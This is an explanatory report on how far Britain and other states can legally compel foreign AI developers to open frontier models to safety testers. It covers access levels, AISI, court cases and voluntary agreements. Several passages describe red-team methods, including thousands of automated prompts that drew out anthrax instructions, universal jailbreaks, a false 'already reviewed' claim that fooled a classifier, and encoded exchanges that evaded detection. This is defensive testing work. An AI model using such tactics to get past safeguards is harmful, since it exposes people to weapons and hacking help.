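# Legal limits on a state's power to test AI firms headquartered abroad

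## What it takes to test a frontier model, and who can do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test these models for dangerous abilities, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network without human help. Nearly all the companies that build frontier models have their headquarters in the United States or China. Most of the governments that want to test them are elsewhere, and a government in London or Seoul has no obvious way to make a company in San Francisco give its officials access to an unreleased model. Whether a government can run a test depends partly on what the test requires. Some tests need only a paid account, while others need access to material that the developer keeps on its own servers.

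### What a tester does

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models. AISI published it before February 2025, while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Staff begin with automated capability tests, in which the model answers questions in a field such as chemistry and a second language model marks the answers against criteria that human experts wrote. They also give the model software tools and a longer task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it has to find hidden data in a target computer system. Experts probe the model by hand as well. In the most laborious studies, AISI measures how much difference the model makes by comparing people who have its help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Because a raw score means little alone, staff compare it with the scores of humans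 or other leading models.

Testers also try to defeat the safeguards a developer has added to prevent misuse. These are mainly training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and separate filters (classifiers) that block a prompt or an answer. According to a New York Times feature that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, a chatbot at first refused to give AISI's "red team", the staff who play the attacker, instructions for making anthrax. The team ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave the instructions. The same team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. AISI's staff have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested. They report their results to the company, which tries to close the gaps.

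Besides working with the model itself, testers read the developer's test results and its accounts of training and safeguards, and they question its engineers. This lets them check the company's public claims and calibrate their own results.

Testers can show that a model is capable of an attack by getting it to carry one out, but failing to do so doesn't show that it is incapable, because a more patient or better-equipped attacker might still succeed. AISI concedes that it is a long way from drawing out everything a well-motivated attacker could. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government accordingly said that the institute would not designate any system "safe" or take any responsibility for release decisions. The terms of access matter so much because better access lets testers find more of what a model can do.

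### The ladder of access

Specialists usually classify access to a model as black-box (prompts in, answers out), grey-box (a partial view of the model's internals) or white-box (a full view). For a legal question, it is more useful to sort access by who can grant or withhold it, which gives five levels.

The lowest level of access is the public product. Any government can open an account, and the company can only close the account or cap its use. The results are weak, however. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the safeguards on a commercial product hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits may keep the number of trials too small for sound statistics. Some models also have no public version. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the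 public because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. When its successor, Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September, only approved partners got access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The only level of access that needs no special permission can therefore be unavailable for the models that worry governments most.

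The next level is API access, in which a tester uses software to send prompts to a model on the developer's servers and receive its answers. The tester can run thousands of trials, connect the model to tools, and sometimes read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This is enough for most of the capability tests described above. But no number of prompts covers everything a user might type, and Charnock and colleagues note that such methods have proved unreliable at detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Many developers sell ordinary API access to anyone, but a tester can use an unreleased model only if the developer allows it. Because the prompts arrive on the developer's machines, the developer could also keep a copy of the test, so AISI wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its prompts.

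When a model refuses a request at this level of access, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to help or has only learned to decline. At the next level, the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, without the training that produces refusals, and lets the tester switch the filters on and off. AISI regards this access as essential, along with the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the tester's own data. With both versions, a tester can see what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards hold back. Developers "frequently" give models with reduced or removed safeguards to the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). For a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights to itself, only the developer can provide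 such a version. The developer has a respectable reason to hesitate, because a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack, as Charnock and colleagues observe.

The fourth rung is internal documents and staff. Charnock and colleagues divide the useful information into training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the company's own test results, and its safety measures. A company can share a little or a lot of each. It might give only a yes-or-no assurance, as when OpenAI told METR, an American non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Or it might share full reports and transcripts, from which a tester could see whether the company had reported only its best runs. Outsiders can no longer learn much of this from publications. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic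 and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their largest systems.

Public accounts differ on how much of this information the AI Security Institute (AISI) gets. On its website, AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while the New York Times feature reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if the companies discuss safety measures freely but not training, though neither account is detailed enough to settle this.

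The deepest level of access is to the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model without the developer. Testers with this access can watch the model's internal activity, alter it, and retrain the model toward any goal they choose. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed. They suggest ways to get most of the benefit without handing over the weights, such as exposing the internals through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or having testers work on the company's premises. Developers still guard the weights closely. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert of RUSI, a London defence think tank, list model theft among seven security risks of outside testing in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a study that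 Google supported.

Developers of open-weight models, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, publish the weights for anyone to download, so a foreign government gets the deepest technical access without asking. The AI Security Institute has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way and found their hacking abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government can therefore have complete access to models a little behind the frontier while it bargains for a few days' API access to the models on it. However, it usually begins testing open-weight models only after the weights are out, when nobody can recall them.

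The ranking is rough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts documents, logs and helpful-only models in a separate category, "outside-the-box", because a tester can have them without seeing the model's internals, or see the internals without having them. According to the same paper, outsiders often get only black-box API access in practice, and the developer decides whether they get even that.

### Why access before release is different

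Pre-release testing means testing a model before the public or selected customers can use it. This gives the developer a chance to act on the result by retraining the model, tightening a filter, restricting who may use it or postponing the launch. The same finding a month after release still helps the government understand what its citizens are exposed to, but it comes too late to prevent the exposure.

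Time limits what such a test can find. AISI sorts its tests into three tiers. A light automated round takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, a standard round with manual work takes another week or two, and a deep round with full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, which is barely enough for AISI's light round. Besides wanting to launch on schedule, developers can argue for short windows because a model may change so much in its last month that testers would examine something different from what the public gets. AISI has considered doing most of its testing earlier, on a similar "proxy" model, though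 it admits that nobody has settled how similar the proxy must be.

Pre-release access is also the hardest kind to compel. A product on sale gives a government leverage on its own territory, such as customers, revenue and a service it might restrict. An unreleased model may exist only on servers abroad, and officials may not know about it until the company tells them. The developer decides when testing happens, which version is tested and how long access lasts. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. In September it did not receive Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic told it that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model. AISI tests by agreement, so the refusal broke no British rule.

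### The testing bodies

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit in November 2023. It is a government research organisation with no regulatory powers. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that it assessed in its first two years. Its website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but that may be out of date, because a parliamentary committee's letter of 4 September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, is addressed to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all give AISI their core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*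 (2026).

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It has much the smaller budget of the two, about $10 million this year according to the New York Times feature. It had nonetheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that its 2024 arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms. CAISI's agreements also cover testing in classified environments. Its position makes up for its smaller budget, because the companies it tests are mostly American.

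The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it is a regulator with legal powers over the companies whose models it examines.

Several other middle powers, states with substantial technical capacity but without the leading developers, have their own institutes. Japan set one up in February 2024 inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and Korea put its institute in a state-funded laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Canada's also dates from 2024, when AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced a partnership with it. Australia opened its centre in 2026, a year after AISI's chief technology officer visited. None of the five received Mythos in April.

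### Where the developers are

AI development is extremely concentrated at the frontier and less so below it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. On Stanford HAI's looser measure of "notable" models, the United States produced 59 in 2025 and China 35. Counting by scale alone, Epoch AI attributes 45 large models to the European Union and 42 to the United Kingdom, while the United States has more than half of the world total and China a quarter.

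American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. France has Mistral. Google DeepMind is harder to place because it has its head office in London and an American parent, and Epoch AI lists it under both countries. Press reports still describe Britain as having no major AI developer. For a government that wants leverage over a company, the parent's location may well matter more than the laboratory's.

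Narayan conceded as much in October 2026, when he announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said that when a country relies on someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any ..." (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A government in that position faces the same three questions at each rung of the ladder: whether it can order the company to give access, whether the company can refuse, and whether the company's home state can forbid access that the company is willing to give.

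## How far a state's legal orders reach a company abroad

To make a foreign developer open its model to testers, a government needs a law that covers the developer and a way to enforce it. International law treats these separately and gives states far more freedom to pass such laws than to enforce them abroad. Parliament can pass an Act that applies to a company in San Francisco, but British officials cannot go there to enforce it.

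### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers call the power to make a rule "jurisdiction to prescribe" and the power to make people obey it "jurisdiction to enforce". Most accounts of the difference start from the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided in 1927. A French steamer, the Lotus, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals had died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for what he did aboard a French ship outside Turkish waters. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case in Turkey's favor.

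The court reasoned that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, but may apply its laws and courts at home to events abroad unless a rule forbids it. Turkey had acted lawfully because it tried the officer in Turkey. Later treaties reversed the result for ship collisions, and many international lawyers think the court allowed states too much freedom, since governments now generally look for a real connection between a state and the conduct it regulates. The bar on enforcement abroad remains much more widely accepted. A British inspector who entered an American data centre without American consent would breach it, but Britain would not breach it by fining a company that refused to run a test in America, provided that it collected the money in Britain.

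### What connects a foreign company to the state

A state's law has extraterritorial reach when it applies to people or conduct outside the state's territory. States usually justify this by pointing to some link with the company.

Sales are the simplest link between a state and a company abroad, because a firm that sells into a market can expect to follow its rules. The EU's AI Act covers developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered. A developer can avoid such a rule by not selling there.

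States also regulate foreign conduct because of its effects at home. American courts developed this idea for cartels in the 1940s, and Britain's Competition Act 1998 similarly covers a price-fixing deal made abroad if the parties carry it out in the UK. Effects are harder to show for an unreleased model, which may not have affected anyone in Britain. A government would have to point to the risk of theft or misuse, or to the developer's other products.

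A state has more authority over a foreign company's local subsidiary than over the foreign company itself. A company registered in Britain is British in law whoever owns its shares, and Britain may regulate what it does anywhere in the world. But its foreign parent is a separate legal person, and the parent usually has the model. Local assets such as bank balances, office leases and customers' unpaid bills matter mainly when a regulator wants to collect a fine. A legislature can also create a link where none exists, as Korea does by requiring larger foreign AI firms to appoint a local representative.

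These links show only that Parliament could bind a foreign company. British courts decide whether a particular Act does so by interpreting it, and they have reached different conclusions about different Acts.

### Three British cases

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) can order the person under investigation "or any other person" to produce documents under a 1987 Act. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. In 2017 the SFO was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, Inc, an American engineering company. The subsidiary handed over some papers and said the rest, if they existed, were with its parent in the United States. The SFO arranged a meeting in London and insisted that officers of the parent attend. When the officers said their board needed time to consider, SFO officials wrote the general counsel's name on a notice they had drafted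 that morning and handed it to her. The notice demanded documents that KBR, Inc held abroad.

In *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), all five UK Supreme Court judges disagreed with a lower court that had upheld the notice because it thought KBR, Inc had a "sufficient connection" to the UK. KBR, Inc had never had an office or carried on business in Britain, and its lawyer's presence in London did not change that. Lord Lloyd-Jones started from the presumption that Parliament does not intend its Acts to bind foreigners abroad. The presumption rests partly on international law and partly on comity, the mutual respect that leads states to keep out of one another's affairs even where no rule requires it. Express words in an Act can displace the presumption, and so can the Act's purpose if it would fail unless the Act applied to foreigners abroad.

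He found neither in the 1987 Act. The SFO argued that fraud crosses borders and that its investigators must be able to follow it. But Parliament had spent decades building a system of mutual legal assistance, in which British prosecutors ask foreign authorities for evidence under agreed conditions, including limits on its use and a duty to return it. Britain signed such a treaty with the United States in 1994. Lord Lloyd-Jones thought it "inherently improbable" that Parliament had meant the SFO to bypass this system by issuing its own demands. He also refused to keep the "sufficient connection" test, because nobody had defined it and the SFO would apply it without a judge's discretion as a check.

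The ruling did not protect companies registered in Britain, and both sides accepted that such a company would have had to produce documents it held overseas. The position of foreign companies that do business in Britain is less certain. The court was not deciding their case, but Lord Lloyd-Jones noted that older company legislation expressly covered them while the 1987 Act did not, and took this as a sign that the SFO's power did not extend to them either.

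Three years later the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result on a different Act. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) suspected carmakers of running a cartel over the recycling of old vehicles. It believed they had agreed parts of the cartel abroad and then put them into effect in Britain. In April 2022 it sent information notices, which order a company to hand over information or face a penalty. The notices covered the British subsidiaries of BMW and Volkswagen and their German parents, neither of which had a UK branch or office. BMW's British company replied that it could not call for the parent's documents. The parent refused to answer, saying that answering voluntarily might also breach German and EU data protection law. The CMA fined it £30,000, plus £15,000 for each further day. In 2023 the High Court and the Competition Appeal Tribunal, ruling jointly, set the notices aside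 and described the CMA's reading of the Act as "obviously wrong".

In *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024), the Court of Appeal restored the CMA's power to demand documents from companies overseas. The judges relied heavily on the purpose of the Competition Act. Without this power, they said, the CMA would be "largely toothless when confronting international cartels" and conspirators would have a "perverse incentive" to organise offshore, according to Lanzkron's *Court of Appeal confirms the CMA has the power to require overseas*. The court also accepted that the CMA could address its notice to a whole corporate group, because the Act defines "person" to include an "undertaking", competition law's term for a parent and its subsidiaries taken as one economic unit. British companies therefore cannot rely on contractual or other limits on their access to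 documents elsewhere in the group, according to Ashurst's *UK Court of Appeal confirms the CMA's information gathering powers apply extra-territorially*.

BMW and Volkswagen appealed. The UK Supreme Court's page for *Bayerische Motoren Werke AG v Competition and Markets Authority* lists the questions as whether the power applies abroad at all, and whether a company must produce documents it does not legally control. The court never answered them. In June 2025, according to the CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), both carmakers agreed to withdraw their appeals, and the CMA reduced to zero BMW's penalty for not responding. Two months earlier, the CMA had already issued a decision imposing fines of more than £77 million. The decision was addressed to foreign parents such as BMW, Toyota and General Motors and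 to British subsidiaries, and the fined companies had admitted their part and settled.

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the web and sells a service that identifies people from them. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, fined it £7.5 million and issued it an enforcement notice for scraping the images of UK residents. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal cancelled the penalty. It held that Clearview's activity was beyond data protection law because the company sold only to law enforcement and national security bodies outside the UK and the EU, and to their contractors (DLA Piper, 2025).

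The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. The UK GDPR, the data protection law Britain inherited from the EU, expressly applies to a company with no British establishment if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. Tivey and Manson (2025), in *ICO v Clearview AI*, call this reach "relatively unusual". The dispute was therefore about whether Clearview's business fell within the law's wording. The tribunal held that it did, and that selling to foreign police forces did not exempt the company, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

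Clearview may still win. The Upper Tribunal decided only that the regulator had jurisdiction, sent the rest of the case back to the lower tribunal, and then gave Clearview permission to appeal. *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope of GDPR* (Crane, 2026) announced that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 19 October 2026. Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete its data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). No ruling had been reported by the start of December.

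### Why the Acts reached different distances

The wording explains the Clearview ruling but not why the SFO and CMA cases came out differently, since both agencies had power over "any person" or a near equivalent. One difference is the penalty. Refusing the SFO is a crime, and British courts are especially reluctant to read an Act as making foreigners criminals for what they do or fail to do in their own countries. Refusing the CMA leads to a civil fine, though falsifying documents is still a crime. The Court of Appeal relied on a similar point in 2019, when it let the tax authority demand information from a British taxpayer living abroad. Refusal was not a crime in that case, and the power covered only people who might owe British tax.

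The investigators also enforce different laws. The Competition Act prohibits cartels agreed abroad if the parties implement them in Britain, so if the CMA could obtain only documents held in Britain, it would often be unable to prove a breach of the rule Parliament gave it to enforce. The SFO could make much the same argument about fraud, but in its case the judges could point to mutual legal assistance as the route Parliament had chosen instead.

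This reconciles the rulings only in part. Lord Lloyd-Jones had warned against using public policy to gloss over differences between Acts, and the Court of Appeal gave policy a great deal of weight. The Supreme Court never heard the carmakers' appeal, so we don't know whether it would have approved of that approach. The question now matters much less to the CMA. The law firm Macfarlanes noted at the time that a bill before Parliament would close the gap in the CMA's powers anyway, and Parliament passed that bill in 2024.

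If an Act created a power to test AI models but did not mention foreign developers, judges would have to choose between these approaches. The government could argue that mutual legal assistance is no substitute, because the 1994 treaty covers criminal matters and a safety test is not a criminal investigation. The developer could answer that building special access to a model requires much more activity abroad than copying documents. Parliament could avoid most of the argument by stating that the Act covers foreign developers, tying the duty to the British market and making refusal a civil matter.

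### Collecting a penalty from abroad

If a company ignores a valid order, the regulator can fine it but normally cannot have a court in the company's home country collect the fine. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another, and American and English courts still follow this principle. Both also apply it to taxes, and English courts apply it to some other claims by which a foreign government asserts its sovereign powers. California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes any "fine or other penalty", so a foreign regulator could not use it to collect a fine from a company in San Francisco.

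The rule against collecting foreign fines follows from the idea in *Lotus*. Collecting a fine is an exercise of state power, and a government that cannot send its bailiffs abroad should not get the same result by suing there. Judges also prefer not to decide which foreign governments' policies deserve their help. English courts will not collect American fines either. Companies have less protection from private claims, because a customer who wins damages in London can often enforce the judgment in the United States. States can also agree to make exceptions, as EU members have done for some of one another's fines, but Britain and the United States have no comparable arrangement for technology regulators' fines. Agencies can still help one another informally, though Dechert (2026) reports tension between American and European regulators over cooperation on digital enforcement.

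European regulators have had little to seize from Clearview, which has no establishment in Europe. France's data regulator fined the company €20 million in 2022 and a further €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying with its order. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, saying that earlier fines elsewhere had not changed the company's conduct and that it would look into holding the directors personally liable.

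A company with substantial business in the country has more reason to cooperate, because a court can reach its revenue and it wants to keep its relationship with the regulator. The carmakers settled with the CMA, and Meta accepted a £450,000 fine from Ofcom, the communications regulator, for inaccurate answers to information notices, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. A government can also put pressure on a company through its local staff if the law makes managers personally answerable for the company's refusal. That can be unfair to an employee who has no say over the parent's decision, and it gives foreign firms a reason to keep senior people out of the country.

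The state's remaining option is to block the product by ordering internet providers, app stores or payment firms in the country to stop serving it. This works even when there are no assets to seize, but the government's own citizens and businesses lose the service. Some companies would rather leave than comply. According to the Society for Computers & Law, Ofcom says several online services it approached about intimate-image abuse have blocked British users themselves. Blocking is also weaker against a model the public cannot use. Britain had no access to Mythos 5.1 to cut off, for example, and could only have threatened to block Anthropic's other products.

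### The same order served on two developers

A hypothetical Act lets a British testing body require "any person" to answer questions, produce documents and give access to a model, with a civil fine for refusal. The body serves the same order on two American developers, Alder and Birch. Alder has a London subsidiary with a hundred researchers. Birch has no company, office or staff in Britain but sells subscriptions to British users over the internet.

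The testing body can summon Alder's London researchers to testify, and they must answer from their own knowledge or face a penalty in Britain. They may have little to tell if the people who trained the model are in California. The testing body cannot summon Birch's staff unless they travel to Britain. It can probably question a visiting executive personally, but the visit alone does not bring the company's files within the order. American courts can order people in their districts to give evidence for a proceeding before a foreign tribunal, but a routine safety test is unlikely to count as such a proceeding. The testing body can still request information from anyone in the world, because a request needs no legal authority, as Lord Phillips remarked in a 2012 case that the Supreme Court followed in KBR.

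Whether the testing body can demand documents held in California depends on how the courts read the Act. If they follow KBR, Alder's subsidiary must produce its own papers, including any stored on American servers, but the parent need not produce its papers. If they follow the carmakers' case, and the Act defines "person" to include a whole corporate group as the Competition Act does, the order covers the parent's test reports too, and the subsidiary cannot refuse on the ground that the parent will not share them. On that reading, the order also legally binds Birch. The testing body could fine Birch, but to enforce the fine it would have to look for money owed to Birch in Britain or threaten to block its service.

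The weights are the hardest to obtain. An order to produce documents or information might not cover a file of numbers that is useless without the software to run it, so the Act would need to mention models expressly. Even then, somebody in the United States would probably have to set up the access, remove the safeguards or send the file. If American law forbade that step, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's. The UK Supreme Court said in KBR that legislation requiring conduct in a foreign state against that state's laws may well breach international law. Alder's London researchers may be able to open the weights from their desks, which makes an order to them look local, but carrying it out could still move the file out of the United States. Birch has no comparable person for the testing body to order. If either company ran its model for British customers from a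 British data centre, a copy of the weights would be in Britain, where a court could in principle authorise officials to inspect it.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind does not fit either description. It started in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with its own Brain research team, much of which was in California. Its head office is in London, and it has long operated through a British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited. The presumption that protected KBR, Inc gives a British company little protection, even for what the company does abroad, and many of the people who build Gemini live where British authorities can summon them. Google also has a large business in Britain that it could lose.

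The main obstacle to compelling tests at Google DeepMind's British company is that no statute allows it, so AISI relies on the company's agreement. If Parliament created a power, the British company could still say that it controls only part of what testers need. Much would depend on which company in the group legally holds the Gemini weights and on where the servers are. If the company holding the weights and the servers are both in California, a British order would raise the question of whether a subsidiary must hand over what only its parent controls, which BMW and Volkswagen took to the Supreme Court and then withdrew. Google could also move sensitive work to California to avoid the power, and Britain would then lose some of the researchers who now give it leverage over the company.

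## Voluntary testing agreements and what they bind

AISI has no legal right to see the models it tests. It is a directorate of a government department, staffed by civil servants, and no Act of Parliament created it or defines its work. No Act was needed, because British ministers can hire researchers, spend money that Parliament has voted and make agreements much as a private employer can, and anyone may test a model that its owner has willingly lent. But only an Act can give officials the power to order a company to hand over a model, and no Act lets AISI do that, delay a release or fine a developer.

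The UK government wrote in 2023 that AISI would exchange information with companies "on a voluntary basis". *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that ministers later promised legislation to underpin its powers, but by July 2025 they were less keen on the idea. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, was asked in Parliament that month whether AISI would get statutory powers. She replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Her answer did not cover unreleased models, which AISI most wants to see and which have no customers for a sector regulator to protect. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, concluded that no British regulator could test an AI system before release or block the release of a dangerous one,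 according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

### What the companies promised

The voluntary approach dates from the weeks before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, when ministers encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. At the summit, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help to test new models before and after release. The agreement was a political statement, and nobody signed a contract. Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee nonetheless took it as a promise to submit new models to the institute, and by May 2024 it had heard that some developers were not doing so. The committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* asked the next government to name the companies that had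 refused and publish their reasons. Because the companies had broken no law, the committee had no stronger sanction to propose.

In January 2026 Narayan was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which companies have kept their commitments.

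At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would treat as intolerable and how they would keep risks below that level. They were more guarded about outside testing, agreeing only to consider, where appropriate, results from evaluators such as independent testers, their home governments, and other bodies those governments thought suitable. A company's home government is the one where it is headquartered, so the Seoul text gives British officials no special claim on OpenAI or Anthropic.

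Clark told Parliament in July 2025 that the government expected the signatories to stand by these commitments, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The same month, a peer complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 without the promised safety card, a document explaining who had tested the model and how. He asked whether such lapses strengthened the case for putting safety testing on a statutory basis. The minister agreed that safety was very important and pointed to AISI's work with companies, according to the UK Parliament record of the debate.

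The government then signed memoranda of understanding with individual developers. A memorandum of this kind states what two sides intend to do and usually creates no legal duties. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first in February 2025. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) mostly concerns public services, start-ups and infrastructure. On testing, the two sides agreed only that Anthropic and AISI would "continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks. They did not specify which models AISI would get access to, or at what stage of development.

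OpenAI promised even less in July 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's partnership with AISI through a new programme for sharing technical information. Both memoranda contain the same closing wording, "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", and neither has an end date.

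Google DeepMind went furthest in December 2025, when it undertook in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) to provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum runs for 36 months, until about the end of 2028. It has no clause for leaving early, but because it too is "voluntary, not legally binding", either side can stop without breaking the law. It also doesn't define "priority", so AISI might get a model weeks before release or on the day of release, with or without safeguards.

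This memorandum is between the government and Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although Demis Hassabis signed it as head of the London laboratory. The promise therefore comes from the American parent, which British law reaches less easily. On the same day, Google DeepMind and AISI announced a separate memorandum on joint research, under which the company would share "proprietary models, data and ideas". Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with AISI on testing since November 2023, so AISI had two years of access before either document.

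English courts give effect to clauses saying that an agreement is not legally binding. In the 1920s the House of Lords refused to enforce a distribution deal for paper goods because the parties had declared that it bound them in honour only. But the judges treated the individual orders that the seller had accepted as ordinary contracts. A non-binding memorandum can likewise be accompanied by smaller agreements that do bind, such as a non-disclosure agreement for a particular test. Anthropic says that AISI tested its models under an agreement, but has not published the terms in its account, so it is unclear which parts, if any, a court would enforce.

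### One test, from May to August 2025

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI described some of this testing in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of a single exercise, which concerned the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT to make biological weapons.

AISI began work in May, before OpenAI had released either product. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, "helpful-only" versions of the model, and the internal guidance that defined forbidden biological content. OpenAI used separate models to monitor conversations for dangerous material, and it let AISI read the reasoning those monitors wrote before deciding whether to flag something. On request, OpenAI could switch off individual protections so that the testers could attack one part at a time. It also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise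 have kept locking the testers out.

The testers looked for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or disguising a request so that it gets past the safeguards, and a universal one works on a wide range of harmful requests. When AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system and AISI attacked the new version. The two teams met roughly weekly, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the findings. This continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, in July and GPT-5 in August.

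AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, for example by closing routes that let harmful material through unmoderated. Others led it to correct its policy enforcement or retrain its classifiers. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned first. That conclusion depends on the banning system, which was switched off for the test, and on attackers being unable to spread their attempts across many accounts.

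Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. The company gave testers several early versions of its classifiers, models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and the classifiers' live scores, so that they could see how close each attack came to succeeding. The testers found that a prompt falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content could get past the classifier, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another attack, which encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them, led the company to redesign the safeguards altogether.

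OpenAI kept the important decisions. The exercise covered biological misuse as OpenAI's policies defined it, and OpenAI decided which prototypes to supply, which reports to act on and when to release the products. It was free to launch with a flaw unrepaired, and it did not state how many of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) reports were still open when GPT-5 came out. Publication was also largely up to the companies. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' websites for the findings, so the most detailed public record of the test comes from OpenAI.

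### Other countries' institutes

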